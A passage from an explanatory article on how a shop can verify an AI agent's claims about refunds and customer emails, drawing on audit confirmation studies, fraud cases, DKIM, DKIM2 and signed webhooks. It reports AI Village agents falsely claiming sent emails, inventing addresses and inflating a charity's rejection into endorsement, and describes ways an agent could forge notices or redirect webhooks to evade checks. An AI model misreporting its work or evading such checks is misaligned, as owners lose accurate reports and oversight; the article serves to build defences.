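| Agreement with a positive request | 4% |
| No reply to a positive request | 12% |
| No reply to a negative request | 8% |

Silence hardly changes the estimate. An objection is far more informative, since none of the 70 customers with a correct balance wrongly disputed it. A few gave a different figure because they had just sent a payment or returned some clothes, and Yeary counted these answers as correct after tracing the reason. One customer's objection exposed a real mistake, a credit the shop had posted to somebody else's account.

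With blank forms, a matching figure is strong evidence, because a customer who hasn't seen the shop's number is unlikely to guess it. A mismatch is weaker evidence than an objection to a positive request. Eight of the 46 customers who filled in a number got it wrong, although the shop's books were right. Blank forms also drew fewer replies in Sauls's bank experiment, where 54% went unanswered, compared with 28% of the forms that stated a balance.

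People answer much more accurately when they look up the answer. In a survey of credit union members that Maynes reported in 1968, 85% of those asked to check their records gave their savings balance to within 1%, compared with 49% of those asked to answer from memory.

A customer's records may not be independent of the company's, however. Many people's only record of a debt is the statement the company sent them. Bates Bros. had recently prepared correct monthly statements, so Yeary's customers could have compared his false figure with a true one. In a real fraud or bookkeeping error, the statement might contain the same false figure as the request, and even a diligent customer would copy it back to the auditor.

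Experiments have produced mixed results on whether customers object more to errors that hurt them. Warren found that they do. Hubbard and Bullington found no significant difference on negative requests, and Yeary found none on positive or negative requests. In Yeary's positive requests, 33 of 68 customers corrected a balance that was too high and 30 of 68 corrected one that was too low. On negative requests, 13 customers corrected each kind of error. His samples were so small that he could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points.

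Engle and Hunton (2001), in *The effects of small monetary incentives on response quality and rates*, reported a result similar to Warren's from a much larger experiment. Across 7,200 requests from four newspapers, they found better replies when the balance was too high. But according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), a university investigation concluded that Hunton had fabricated data in two other papers, and the American Accounting Association then retracted 25 more. The association found no evidence that his co-authors knew. The newspaper result may be sound, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

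The size of the error had some effect on whether customers corrected it. When the balance was too high, 20 of 34 of Yeary's customers corrected a 20% error, and 13 of 34 corrected a 5% error. When the balance was too low, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Auditors seem to overestimate how well confirmations work. In *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, Armitage surveyed practising auditors and found that their estimates of the detection rate were 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the rates measured in experiments.

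These customers were mostly private individuals with small debts who answered letters about fifty years ago. A payment processor that looks up a refund in its database should be much more accurate, so any mistake is more likely to be in the request it receives. *An Exploration of Bank Confirmation Process Automation* (2020) covers auditors' errors in electronic requests to banks, and most of these errors involved an invalid account number.

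### Four false confirmations

None of those customers was trying to deceive anybody. The best evidence of deliberate deception comes from enforcement cases. In *Enforcement release evidence on the audit confirmation process*, Janvrin, Caster and Elder (2010) examined cases brought by the SEC, the US securities regulator. They found companies that colluded with customers or suppliers, managers who asked auditors not to confirm certain accounts, and auditors who failed to check where replies came from. The Journal of Accountancy describes another set of SEC cases against auditors, 29% of which involved failures in confirming receivables.

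The frauds at Peregrine Financial, Parmalat, Wirecard and Longtop each worked differently. All four predate the current AS 2310, but its rules help show where each confirmation went wrong.

Peregrine Financial, a futures broker in Iowa, was supposed to keep its customers' money in a separate bank account. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, took money from the account for nearly twenty years and forged bank statements to hide the gap. He knew that auditors and regulators would write to the bank, so he rented a post office box and put its address on the forged statements as if it were the bank's. When a request arrived, he filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted the form back. He described this in a signed confession that prosecutors quoted when they charged him in July 2012. By then the firm was reporting more than $220 million in customer funds at the bank,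 but the account held about $5 million.

The people checking had sent their own letters and received signed replies directly. But they took the bank's address from documents the firm had supplied, so the rule about properly addressed requests did not protect them. The fraud ended when the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, switched to an electronic service that contacted the bank without using Wasendorf's address. He confessed within days of authorising the firm to use the service.

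A Cayman Islands subsidiary of Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed to have €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America, and its auditors accepted a single letter on the bank's letterhead as confirmation. According to the SEC's complaint of December 2003, the letter was forged and the account did not exist. Parmalat's staff reportedly made the letter with a scanner and passed it through a fax machine to make it look authentic. The auditors' request reportedly went out through Parmalat's own mail, which would have broken the rule that the auditor must send it directly.

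Parmalat then had trouble repaying a €150 million bond, which made little sense for a company that reported billions in cash. When someone asked Bank of America about the letter, the bank said it had not written it. The auditors could have learned this months earlier by contacting the bank at an address or telephone number they had found themselves.

Wirecard, a German payments company, said that a trustee held large sums on its behalf, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. For several years its auditor, EY, accepted confirmations of the Singapore balances from the trustee without getting them from the bank. The trustee depended on Wirecard for the business, and the bank was the party that knew whether the money was there. Relying on the trustee may still have seemed reasonable, since the accounts were supposedly in its name. AS 2310 requires auditors to consider a confirming party's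 bias and to find a source that knows the facts.

In June 2020, two Philippine banks told EY, Wirecard's auditor, that documents showing €1.9 billion in accounts at the banks were spurious. Wirecard's management board soon said that the money probably did not exist, and the company filed for insolvency. Even a genuine document from a trustee may not be evidence of what a bank holds.

The fraud at Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company listed in New York, is harder to guard against. Its auditor, Deloitte's Chinese firm, had obtained confirmations from the company's banks. In May 2011 it made follow-up visits to some of the banks, where staff said that earlier replies were false, that they had no record of some transactions, and that Longtop had large loans the confirmations had left out. Deloitte began a second formal round of confirmations, but Longtop's officials stopped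 it within hours. They told banks that Deloitte was not the company's auditor, and they seized some of Deloitte's papers. Deloitte described these events in its resignation letter, which Longtop filed with the SEC.

The letter does not establish who wrote the false replies. Some observers alleged that employees at the banks had helped Longtop. If they did, the auditor could have written to the right address, received a direct answer from a real bank employee and still had a false confirmation. Only the rule about the confirming party's honesty helps much here, and an auditor may have no reason to doubt a bank clerk. Deloitte found the problem by asking the same banks again in a different way.

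### Asking about the $142

Many shops already use a form of negative confirmation when they assume that the agent issued its refunds correctly unless a customer complains. In Yeary's study, only 7 of the 33 customers who received a negative request with a balance 20% too high objected. Those errors averaged only about $9, and a customer still waiting for a $142 refund is more likely to write in, but one who has received it twice has little reason to.

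The shop can do better by asking the processor directly, through an address it already knows, for instance from its own contract. Using a refund page link or a support number supplied by the agent would repeat the mistake at Peregrine. The shop should also avoid checking through a dashboard that the operator runs, since the operator could alter what it displays. A callback that the processor sends to the operator's address has a similar weakness.

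The shop should make this check with a login that neither the agent nor the operator holds, ideally one that can read records but not change them. An agent with access to the same login may be able to redirect the processor's notices to another email address, or issue the missing refund just before the shop looks. The shop should therefore compare the time of the refund with the time of the agent's claim, since a refund issued on Thursday does not support a report made on Monday.

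The shop should ask the question in the blank form, by requesting a list of every refund on order 5512. Somebody has to check the records to answer that, and the list would also show a double refund. "Did you refund $142 on order 5512?" is easy to answer yes without checking, whether the question goes to a hurried support worker or an AI model. If the shop gives the job to another AI model, it can withhold the agent's report from that model until the answer arrives, as Advani did with the closing message in the best-scoring test.

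The shop also has to decide which refunds to check, and it shouldn't leave that choice to the agent. If the shop starts from the agent's reports, it can find refunds that the agent claimed but never issued, but not refunds that the agent issued and never reported. To find those, it has to start from the processor's full list of refunds and look for a returned item matching each one.

If the processor shows $124, the shop has an exception to explain. The agent may have mistyped the number, or correctly deducted an $18 return fee and then reported the full price. If the processor shows nothing, the shop should first check that it searched for the right order in the right account, because many auditors' errors come from invalid account numbers. A page that fails to load is a non-response, which isn't evidence for or against the refund. The shop can try again later, or check whether the processor's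 next payment to its bank account is $142 lower than its sales would suggest.

The shop can also ask the customer whether the money arrived, but the customer could gain by saying no, because the shop might then send a second refund. A blank question, such as "What refunds from us can you see on your statement since May 3?", helps here too.

Some operators supply both the agent and the payment service. The processor's answer then comes from the same company whose agent the shop is checking, so the shop should seek confirmation from its own bank or the customer's instead.

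Even an independent processor can confirm only what it knows first-hand. If the refund carries the note "boots returned in good condition", the agent probably wrote that note when it requested the refund, and the processor just stored it. Somebody at the shop has to inspect the boots to confirm their condition.

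## Email signatures, server replies and bounces

The payment processor can confirm whether the refund happened, but not whether the agent emailed the customer about it. No single company sees everything that happens to an email. The shop's email service sends it, the customer's mail provider receives it, and only the customer knows whether anybody read it.

### One message and the records it leaves

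Suppose the shop's domain is boots.example and the customer's address is at mail.example. The agent asks SendGrid to send the message, and SendGrid queues it and starts a log entry. As the message leaves, SendGrid's server adds a digital signature on behalf of boots.example using *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a standard that helps mail providers filter out spam and forged senders.

SendGrid's server then contacts the server at mail.example over SMTP, the protocol mail servers use to pass messages to each other. It sends a return address for failure notices, then the customer's address, then the message. The receiving server answers with a code. A 250 means that it accepts the message and takes responsibility for delivering it or reporting a failure. A code starting with 4 means "try again later", and a code starting with 5 is a refusal, for example because the address does not exist.

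An agent's statement "I emailed the customer" contains the same five kinds of claim as its statement about the refund: the agent sent the message, the customer's mail provider received it, the provider put it in the customer's mailbox, the customer learned about the refund, and the shop had authorised the email.

| Record | Who makes it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| SendGrid's log | SendGrid | The agent, or someone else with access to the account, sent the message |
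| DKIM signature on the message | SendGrid, with a key for the shop's domain | The shop's domain handled this text |
| 250 reply | The customer's mail server | The provider received the message |
| Receiving server's log | The customer's mail provider | The provider received the message and put it in a particular folder |
| Bounce | The customer's mail server, or the sender's | The message went out but did not reach the mailbox |
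| Read notice | The customer's mail program | The message reached the mailbox and the program displayed it |
| Human reply | The customer | The customer got the message and read at least some of it |

None of these records shows that the shop authorised the email.

The 250 reply is the earliest record from the recipient's side. The receiving server sends it to SendGrid unsigned, so the shop has only SendGrid's report of it. SendGrid has little reason to invent a reply, but an operator that runs its own mail server could write "250" in its log without contacting anybody.

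Bulk email services usually mark a message "delivered" once the receiving server returns a 250 code. An agent that reads this status and reports "the customer got my email" is claiming too much, since the server may have put the message in a spam folder or may bounce it later.

The customer's mail provider has the best record of what happened next, but a shop can rarely see it. If the customer is a company, its IT department can search for the message, and the 250 reply often includes a reference number that makes the search easier. A free webmail provider is unlikely to search its logs for a stranger.

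A *read notice* is a message that the customer's mail program sends back when it displays an email, if the sender asked for one. Many programs ignore the request or let the user refuse, so a missing notice is very weak evidence that the email went unread. Bulk email services often use a hidden image instead, and count the message as opened when something downloads the image. The sender's own service keeps that record, and it can be wrong because Apple's mail program can download images in the background even if the customer never opens the message.

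A reply such as "Thanks, but I still don't see the $142" is much better evidence, because it shows that the customer read about the refund. An automatic out-of-office reply shows only that the message reached the customer's mail system. The shop should also check whether the customer is answering the agent's message or Stripe's notice. This is easy because most mail programs copy the original message's identifier into the reply.

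### How DKIM works

To sign the refund email, SendGrid's server first computes a hash of the body, including any attachments. It then chooses which header lines to sign, usually including the sender, recipient, subject and date. It writes a new header line with the body hash, the list of chosen headers, the domain boots.example, and a *selector*, a label such as "may26" that identifies one of the domain's keys. Finally, it signs the chosen headers and the new line with the private key.

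The receiving server finds the matching public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. In this case it looks under may26._domainkey.boots.example. It recomputes the body hash, compares it with the one in the message, and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has altered the body or a signed header line, but passes if they have changed only an unsigned header line.

A domain can have several selectors, each with its own key. The shop could use one for SendGrid and another for its office mail, and could revoke SendGrid's key by deleting one DNS entry. A separate selector for the agent's mail would also help the shop distinguish it from mail written by staff.

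The signature on the agent's outgoing email comes from the shop's side. It shows that boots.example, or a service acting for it, handled this text, but not who wrote it or whether anyone received it. SendGrid would sign a message the same way whether it came from the agent, a manager or a thief with the shop's password.

Even a signed "To" line doesn't prove that the email was sent to that address. Mail servers deliver to the *envelope* address, which the sending server gives over SMTP and which does not have to match the "To" line. An operator could address an email to the customer, send it only to its own test mailbox, and show the shop a copy with a valid signature. The copy in the agent's "Sent" folder is even weaker evidence. It usually has no DKIM signature, because the outgoing server signs the message after the mail program has saved its copy.

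Signatures on incoming mail are more useful. If the customer replies, mail.example normally signs the reply, and an agent that passes it on cannot change the signed text without breaking the signature. Stripe would normally sign its refund notice to the customer with its own domain, so the customer could save the original message and send it to the shop as an attachment. A screenshot or pasted text loses the signature, and ordinary forwarding usually does too. The shop also has to check that the signature is from Stripe's domain, because a forger can easily put a valid signature from another domain on a fake notice.

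A customer's reply often quotes the agent's original email. The customer's signature covers the quotation, but it shows only that the customer's account sent that text, and the customer could have edited it first.

### Bounces and invented addresses

A *bounce* is an email that reports a failed delivery. If mail.example refuses the message during the SMTP exchange, the sending side writes the bounce. If mail.example accepts the message but then cannot deliver it, mail.example writes the bounce, so only this kind comes from the counterparty. A genuine bounce contradicts the claim that the customer got the email, but it supports the claim that the agent sent one.

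Bounces are easy to forge, because anyone can write an email that looks like one. An agent that never emailed the customer could show the shop a forged bounce to explain why the customer heard nothing.

In the AI Village project, AI agents pursue goals in public, with their own computers and email accounts. The project's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude models from 2025 tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. The models had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen of the emails reached a person. If one of these agents had reported "I contacted 300 people", its own request log would have supported the claim, but the receiving servers' records would have contradicted it.

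In another case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails for its online store. A fan of the project wrote to the agent and pointed out that it had not sent them. AI Village does not describe the fan as one of the intended recipients, so this was an observer's objection, not a counterparty record. Bounces could not have exposed the false claim, because unsent emails cannot bounce.

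The agents also misreported a reply that did arrive. The charity Heifer International turned down their benefits-eligibility screening tool in separate emails to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined, but also that it had "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of further emails, until Opus 4.1 was telling other organisations that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1 still had the rejection in its notes. AI Village found no stated intention to lie in the models' reasoning. Anyone who read Heifer's two emails would have known the claim was false, so owners have good reason to read important replies in the mailbox rather than in the agent's summary.

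A message can also reach the wrong address. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person mailing list for invitations. The agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. One agent then tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and collected the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. An invitation sent to the rebuilt list could have produced a 250 reply for every address without reaching any potential guests.

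A missing bounce is better evidence that an email reached someone when the address came from a reliable source than when the agent invented it. Suppose that one in five failed emails disappears without a bounce, perhaps because the receiving domain accepts mail for any address. The next table applies that assumption to two hypothetical batches of 300 emails. In the first, the agent invents most of the addresses, as in AI Village, and 40 emails reach a person. In the second, the addresses come from customers' orders, and 295 emails reach a person.

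| | Mostly invented addresses | Addresses from orders |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a person | 40 | 295 |
| Fail with a bounce | 208 | 4 |
| Fail without a bounce | 52 | 1 |
| Chance that an email without a bounce failed | 57% | 0.3% |

The shop should therefore check that the agent used the address on the order before treating the absence of a bounce as evidence that the email reached the intended recipient.

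### Checking 129,000 old emails

DKIM signatures can stay in a mailbox for years, and journalists have used them to check leaked emails. The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) describes one such check. A conservative political researcher had given the newspaper a portable drive that reportedly held data from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, son of then US president Joe Biden. The newspaper asked Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Jake Williams, of the security research group IANS, to examine the drive independently.

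The two experts together verified nearly 22,000 of about 129,000 emails, or 17%. The first expert verified only 1,828, and the second reached the higher number by overcoming technical problems that the first could not solve. With only the first expert's results, the newspaper would have had to treat about 20,000 authentic emails as unverified.

About 107,000 emails remained unverified, but this did not show that they were fake. Many had no signature that anybody could check. Some mail providers use DKIM less rigorously than others, and about 16,000 of the verified emails had come through Google, which uses it rigorously. Emails that the laptop's owner had sent might also lack a signature, for the same reason as the copies in an agent's "Sent" folder.

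Verifying some of the emails did not prove the others authentic, either. Other people had accessed and copied the data for nearly three years, and somebody had created new folders on the drive in September 2020. A forger could have hidden ten fake emails among thousands of real ones. The experts found no clear evidence of tampering, but earlier handling of the drive had damaged files that might have revealed it.

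As with a missing refund record, a missing signature is suspicious only if a real email would probably have had one. Suppose that 1% of the emails in a collection are fake and that none of the fakes has a valid signature. If 98% of the genuine emails have a signature that someone can still check, an email without one has a 34% chance of being fake. If only 17% of the genuine emails have one, the chance is 1.2%, barely more than the 1% before the check.

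The Washington Post therefore also looked for outside information. Swedish government records confirmed emails about office space that Hunter Biden had rented. Bank documents obtained by Senate investigators supported other emails, and the newspaper confirmed some with other recipients. One much-discussed email about a business deal had no verifiable signature, but one of its recipients publicly said it was genuine. An auditor would want to know whether that recipient had an interest in the answer.

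CBS News later commissioned a review of a different copy of the data, the one that the owner of a computer repair shop had given to federal investigators in 2019. It contained more than 120,000 emails. The examiner found no sign of tampering and had no doubt that Hunter Biden had created the data. A copy with a well-documented history can therefore support the authenticity of unsigned emails. The finding does not extend to every file on the newspaper's drive, because some copies that circulated later appeared to contain added data.

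Even a valid signature leaves some questions open. Ford (2020), in *Fact Check*, discusses a 2015 email from the same collection, in which an adviser to the Ukrainian energy company Burisma mentioned an introduction to Joe Biden. The security researcher Robert Graham had checked its signature and found that nobody had altered the text, but Ford points out that the check could not show whether the contents were true or who controlled the two accounts. Green and Williams also warned that hackers who had broken into a company's mail system might be able to forge emails that pass the check.

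A shop should read a merchant's signed email with the same caution. If an email from the merchant's support address reads "we have issued your refund", the signature shows that the merchant's mail system sent that message. The merchant's AI agent may have written it, and that agent can also report a success that didn't happen.

### Publishing old keys

Green thinks email providers should stop people from using DKIM in this way. A signature only has to work for the hours or days a message takes to arrive, but it lasts as long as someone keeps the message. A thief who breaks into a mailbox can therefore prove that years of stolen emails are real, which makes them more valuable for blackmail.

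In 2020, Green asked Google to replace its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then use an old key to sign a fake email backdated to when Google used that key. A valid signature on a newly leaked email from that period would no longer prove that the email was genuine, so its owner could plausibly deny having written it.

Replacing the keys without publishing the old private keys would not be enough, because people archive the public keys. Google used a single key from 2012 to 2016, and Graham could still check the 2015 email against it in 2020.

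This privacy also deprives honest people of evidence. Suppose a customer writes "the $142 has arrived" and later demands a second refund. If the customer's provider has published its key by then, the signature on the first email no longer rules out forgery by the shop. Green thinks even a large provider could change keys every few weeks, and a refund dispute can easily last longer than that. People who don't know about the published keys may also believe a forgery because it has a valid signature.

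Green answers that email users never asked for permanent proof, and that those who want it can choose to sign their messages with other tools. Investigators with a warrant could still get emails directly from the provider, which are better evidence than copies of unknown origin.

The shop could also protect itself in advance by having an independent timestamping service record a hash of the customer's signed email while the key is still secret. The shop could later show that the email existed before outsiders could have forged it. Green accepts that this would work, but is more concerned about thieves who break into mailboxes full of old messages.

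### What DKIM2 would change

*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) is a draft successor to DKIM and not yet a standard. The August version offered two signing methods, neither of them post-quantum. The latest version, dated 1 November, adds a post-quantum method, which would help anyone who needs to rely on a signed email years later.

The main change in DKIM2 is that each server that signs the message also signs its envelope, meaning the return address and the recipient addresses for that step. The next server compares these with the addresses it gets over SMTP. A forwarding service normally adds its own signature when it sends the message to another address, so the message builds up a signed record of its route. A server that changes the text has to record how to undo the change, so that later servers can check the original. It can instead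 declare that the old body is unrecoverable, but then the message no longer passes the full check.

An operator that addressed an email to the customer but sent it to a test mailbox would now normally have to sign the test mailbox's address, which would reveal where the email went. But the draft allows a server to sign more recipient addresses than it uses, so an operator with its own mail server could sign both addresses, send the email only to the test mailbox, and have a copy that passes every check. The signed address is still the sender's own statement about where the message was going.

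DKIM2 also makes it easier to detect *replay*, in which a spammer obtains one message with a valid signature and resends it to thousands of people. The original DKIM signature stays valid however many times the message is resent. Under DKIM2, the spammer's server has to add its own signature, which reveals that it handled the message. A service that legitimately forwards a message to several addresses has to mark its signature "exploded", and a large mail provider can look for repeated copies without that mark. The full check also fails if any signature is more than 14 days old when the message arrives.

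These rules work best at the moment of delivery. To repeat the full check months later, a shop needs the envelope addresses the servers used and a reliable arrival time. A saved copy of the email usually has its arrival time only in the "Received" lines, where each server records when it got the message, and DKIM2 does not sign those lines.

DKIM2 leaves several other headers unsigned, including "Authentication-Results", where the receiving provider records whether the signatures passed. It also leaves out every header whose name starts with "X-", since mail systems use these for their own purposes. Anyone with a copy of the email can add or change these headers without breaking the signature. An agent could therefore give the shop a fake email with a false record that it passed all checks, so the shop has to verify the signature itself.

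Forging a bounce would become much harder. When a server accepts a message and later reports that it could not deliver it, it has to sign the bounce with a domain that matches one of the recipient addresses. The bounce also includes the original message, or at least its headers, and the server that receives the bounce should check that it sent that message. An agent could not invent a valid bounce from mail.example without a key for that domain.

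If the customer's address forwards mail elsewhere, a bounce may travel back one server at a time, with each forwarding server removing the details of where it had sent the message. The shop would learn that delivery had failed, but not at which final address. This protects the customer's privacy but makes the cause of the failure harder to find.

Many failed deliveries would still leave no signed record. Clayton and colleagues advise servers to refuse unwanted mail during the SMTP exchange where they can, because a later bounce may go to someone whose address a spammer has forged. Neither that refusal nor a 250 reply is signed, so the shop would still depend on SendGrid's log for both. A sender can ask for feedback on how the other side handled a message, but the draft does not define what the feedback would contain or where it would go. DKIM2 would thus give the shop signed evidence of some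 failed deliveries but no signed receipts for successful ones. Businesses that exchange orders and invoices electronically can get such receipts from other protocols.

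## Webhook callbacks from payment and other services

A *webhook*, or callback, is a message that a service sends automatically to a chosen web address when an event occurs. Payment processors can use webhooks to notify a shop immediately, whereas a shop that wants to know what happened to an email has to search a log or wait for a reply.

When the agent refunds the boots, it sends Stripe a request and gets a reply. If the shop has registered a web address, Stripe also sends a webhook there. The webhook doesn't pass through the agent, which may not know it exists. Stripe allows up to 16 destinations on one account, so the shop can add its own even if the operator already has one. It should add one, because the person checking has to control the channel. The shop will then also hear about refunds the agent never mentioned.

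### A notice of the $142 refund

Suppose the agent issues the refund at 15:00 UTC on Monday, May 4, 2026. Stripe creates a record of the refund and a separate record of the event, then sends a notice in one of two formats. A *snapshot* event includes a copy of the refund with its amount and status at that moment. A *thin* event, the format that Stripe's *How events work* recommends for new software, contains little more than identifiers. For this refund, it would include roughly the following, with the identifiers shortened:

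| Field | Value | Use to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | evt_65UI… | Recognising a repeat of the same notice |
| Type | v1.refund.created | Learning that somebody created a refund |
| Time | 2026-05-04, 15:00:00 UTC | Comparing with the time of the agent's claim |
| Live mode | true | Ruling out a test |
| Request ID | req_v2y9… | Finding the matching request in the operator's log |
| Refund ID | re_1Nis… | Looking up the refund |

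The live-mode field matters because developers often try out agents in a sandbox, Stripe's test environment. A refund there produces a similar notice, but no money moves. An agent connected to the sandbox by mistake could mistake a test refund for a real one and report it.

The thin notice does not include the amount. Stripe's software takes amounts in cents, so an agent that enters 142 instead of 14200 refunds $1.42 instead of $142. The shop would get the same kind of notice either way and would have to look up the refund to see the mistake.

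### Checking that Stripe sent it

Anyone can send a message to a public web address, so the shop has to check where this one came from. Stripe adds a header line called "Stripe-Signature", which contains a timestamp and a code:

`t=1777906800,v1=[64 characters]`

The timestamp is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, here 15:00 UTC on May 4. The shop's software joins the timestamp, a full stop and the body of the message exactly as it arrived:

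`1777906800.{"id":"evt_65UI…","type":"v1.refund.created",…}`

It then computes a shared-secret code (HMAC) for this string with SHA-256. The key is a secret beginning with "whsec_" that Stripe generates separately for each destination. The result should match the code after "v1=".

Next, the software compares the timestamp with its own clock. By default, Stripe's libraries reject messages more than five minutes old, which stops an attacker from resending a captured genuine notice a week later. The attacker can't update the timestamp, because the code covers it. When Stripe retries a delivery, it makes a new timestamp and code. Setting the five-minute tolerance to zero turns the time check off rather than making it stricter.

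A shop that wants to keep the notice as evidence should store the header and the unprocessed text, because software that reads and rewrites the message may change the spacing, and then the code no longer matches. Anyone who rechecks the notice a month later must also relax the five-minute limit and use the secret that was in use when the notice was sent, which the shop may have since replaced.

### Convincing somebody else

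This check can convince the shop but not a customer who says no refund exists, because the shop holds the same secret as Stripe and could have written the notice itself. The shop should likewise doubt a webhook from the operator's own server, because the operator could have written it.

Forging a signed webhook takes very little skill for anyone who has the secret. Library documentation on Tessl, a site for software developers, describes a function in Stripe's own code that uses the secret to generate a signature header for any text. Developers use it to test their software, but an operator could use it to forge a notice of a refund that never happened.

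Shared-secret codes are the usual choice for webhooks, according to Svix, a company that sells webhook software. Some services use a private key instead. PayPal signs its webhooks with a key that only it holds and publishes the matching public key in a certificate, so outsiders can check the signature too.

PayPal's signature is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers a checksum of the message body rather than the body itself. The signed string contains the transmission ID, the time, the recipient's webhook ID, and a CRC32 checksum of the body. CRC32 detects accidental damage but offers no protection against deliberate changes, because anyone can edit a message and then adjust a few characters elsewhere in it to keep the checksum the same.

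An operator with a genuine notice of a $14.20 refund could therefore change the amount to $142.00, add a meaningless field to restore the original checksum, and show the shop a notice with a valid signature. The signature would prove that PayPal sent some message to that webhook at that time, but not that the message contained this text.

Each PayPal message includes the web address of the certificate used to check its signature, and PayPal's sample code downloads the certificate from whatever address is given. A forger who knows the webhook ID could therefore sign a false notice with their own key and link to their own certificate. Wasendorf did much the same at Peregrine when he supplied the bank's address himself. The shop's software should accept certificates only from PayPal's own domain.

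*Standard Webhooks*, a shared specification that any service can adopt, offers a public-key method without the checksum problem. *Standard Webhooks 1.0.0* (Willison, 2023) describes it as a loose specification from a committee that included representatives of Zapier and Twilio. *Standard Webhooks Implementation in Go* (pkg.go.dev, 2025) lists two signing methods: a shared-secret code marked "v1" and an Ed25519 public-key signature marked "v1a".

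The software company Starbridge uses the public-key method, signing a message's ID, timestamp and whole body with its private key, according to its *Signature Verification*. If a payment processor did the same, both the shop and the customer could rely on a refund notice that the operator passed on.

Neither Ed25519 nor the RSA method in PayPal's example is post-quantum, but that matters little for a refund dispute that ends within months.

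### What the event means

A valid notice with the type "refund.created" shows only that a refund exists. To judge the agent's claim, the shop also needs its status. Stripe uses five:

| Status | Meaning | Bearing on "I refunded $142" |
|---|---|---|
| Requires action | Stripe has asked the customer for bank details, which some payment methods need | The agent started a refund, but it cannot go ahead yet |
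| Pending | The refund has not gone through | The agent started a refund, but it may still fail |
| Succeeded | Stripe expects the money to arrive | The claim is correct so far |
| Failed | The refund did not go through, or the bank sent the money back | The customer needs the money some other way |
| Canceled | Somebody stopped the refund before it reached the customer | The agent may have issued it, but the customer won't get it |

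Even a "succeeded" status does not prove that the customer's bank has credited the $142. If Stripe had to ask the customer for bank details, the refund can go from "succeeded" back to "requires action" when the bank returns the money, for instance because the customer mistyped the account number.

Since April 2025, Stripe has also given the reason for a pending refund (Stripe, *Adds a field explaining why refunds are pending*, 2025). If the reason is "processing", the shop can wait. If it is "insufficient_funds", the shop has to add money to its Stripe balance, or the refund will eventually fail. An agent that then reports "the refund is on its way" would be misleading the shop, even though Stripe accepted the agent's request.

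The reason a refund failed can help show who was responsible. If the card had expired, the failure has nothing to do with the agent. The reason "merchant_request" means that the refund failed at the business's request. At present, a business can cancel card refunds only through the Dashboard, Stripe's website for account holders. If someone cancelled the $142 refund an hour after the agent reported it, an agent with only an API key (a password for software) could not have done it, so the shop should look for a person, or a browser-using agent, with a Dashboard login.

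Notices can arrive out of order, so the last one to arrive may not give the current status. A "refund.updated" notice may not contain a new status, because Stripe also sends one when it adds the refund's reference number.

A missing webhook is weak evidence that no refund exists. The shop's server may have been down for longer than the three days over which Stripe and PayPal retry delivery, or the webhook destination may not have been set up to receive refund events. A second webhook is equally weak evidence of a second refund, because Stripe sometimes delivers the same event twice or creates two events for one change. The shop should count refund IDs rather than webhooks, and look up the refunds if an expected webhook doesn't arrive.

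If the operator says it never heard that the refund had failed, that claim is easier to check, because the shop can look at Stripe's record of delivery attempts until the event is about 15 days old. "Delivered" means that the operator's server answered with a success code. Like a mail server's 250 reply, this doesn't show that anyone read the message, and Stripe advises developers to send the code before their software does any slow work with the notice.

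### Looking up the refund

The shop gets much better evidence if it uses the webhook as a prompt to ask Stripe directly. Stripe's *Set up events* recommends fetching the latest record before any critical action, since the copy in a snapshot event may be out of date. For the boots, the shop's software could do the following:

1. Check the signature and timestamp, and take the refund ID from the notice.
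2. Request that refund from Stripe with an API key that can read refunds but not create or change anything, and that neither the agent nor the operator holds.
3. Check that the refund belongs to the payment for order 5512, that the amount is 14200 cents, and that the currency is right.
4. Record the status, and ask again later if it is still pending.

A forged webhook cannot make the shop believe in a refund that doesn't exist, because the shop gets the refund's details from Stripe. But a forger could supply the ID of a real refund, such as $142 paid to a different customer, so the shop has to check the payment as well as the amount. Stripe's *List all refunds* shows that each refund record includes the ID of the original payment, which the shop can match to its order.

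The shop's software should also send the request to an address it already knows. Stripe's thin events make this easy because they give only the last part of the address, and the software supplies Stripe's domain itself. PayPal's notices contain complete links to the event and the payment. A forged notice could link to the forger's server instead, and software that follows the link without checking the domain could receive a false confirmation.

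The event and the refund record can differ without either being wrong. Nobody can change an event after Stripe creates it, but the refund record shows the latest status. If the refund now reads "failed", the shop needs the earlier events to judge whether the agent's report was accurate on Monday. The shop can see full events for only 30 days, and after that only a summary for up to 13 months. Since a failed refund can take up to 30 days to come back, the shop should save each event when it arrives.

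Like the refund page, Stripe's response to the lookup has no signature that the shop could show to a customer. Unless the payment system also issues signed receipts, the customer would have to check with their bank or watch the shop log in.

### When the agent can change the address or read the secret

An agent with permission to edit the list of webhook destinations can hide a notice without forging anything. It could redirect the shop's notices to another server or disable the destination. More subtly, it could unsubscribe the shop from "refund.failed" events, so the shop would hear about each new refund but might never hear that one had failed. If the shop later restores the setting, Stripe does not automatically send the missed notices, and the shop has to retrieve them within the 30 days.

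Stripe's *Types of events* includes a "ping" event for testing the connection to a destination. A regular ping would reveal a destination that the agent had left redirected or disabled, but the shop would have to inspect the settings to find a missing event type.

An agent that can read the secret can forge a notice that passes the signature check, but it cannot stop the real ones. The shop can make forgery harder by accepting webhooks only from the IP addresses that Stripe publishes. It can also replace the secret, and the old one then expires immediately or, if the shop chooses a delay, within 24 hours. A public-key method such as Starbridge's avoids this problem because the shop's server needs only the public key, which doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

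The agent may have seen the secret for an innocent reason. If the shop asked it to set up the webhook, Stripe may have returned the secret as part of the setup. The shop should then replace the secret and store the new one where the agent can't read it.

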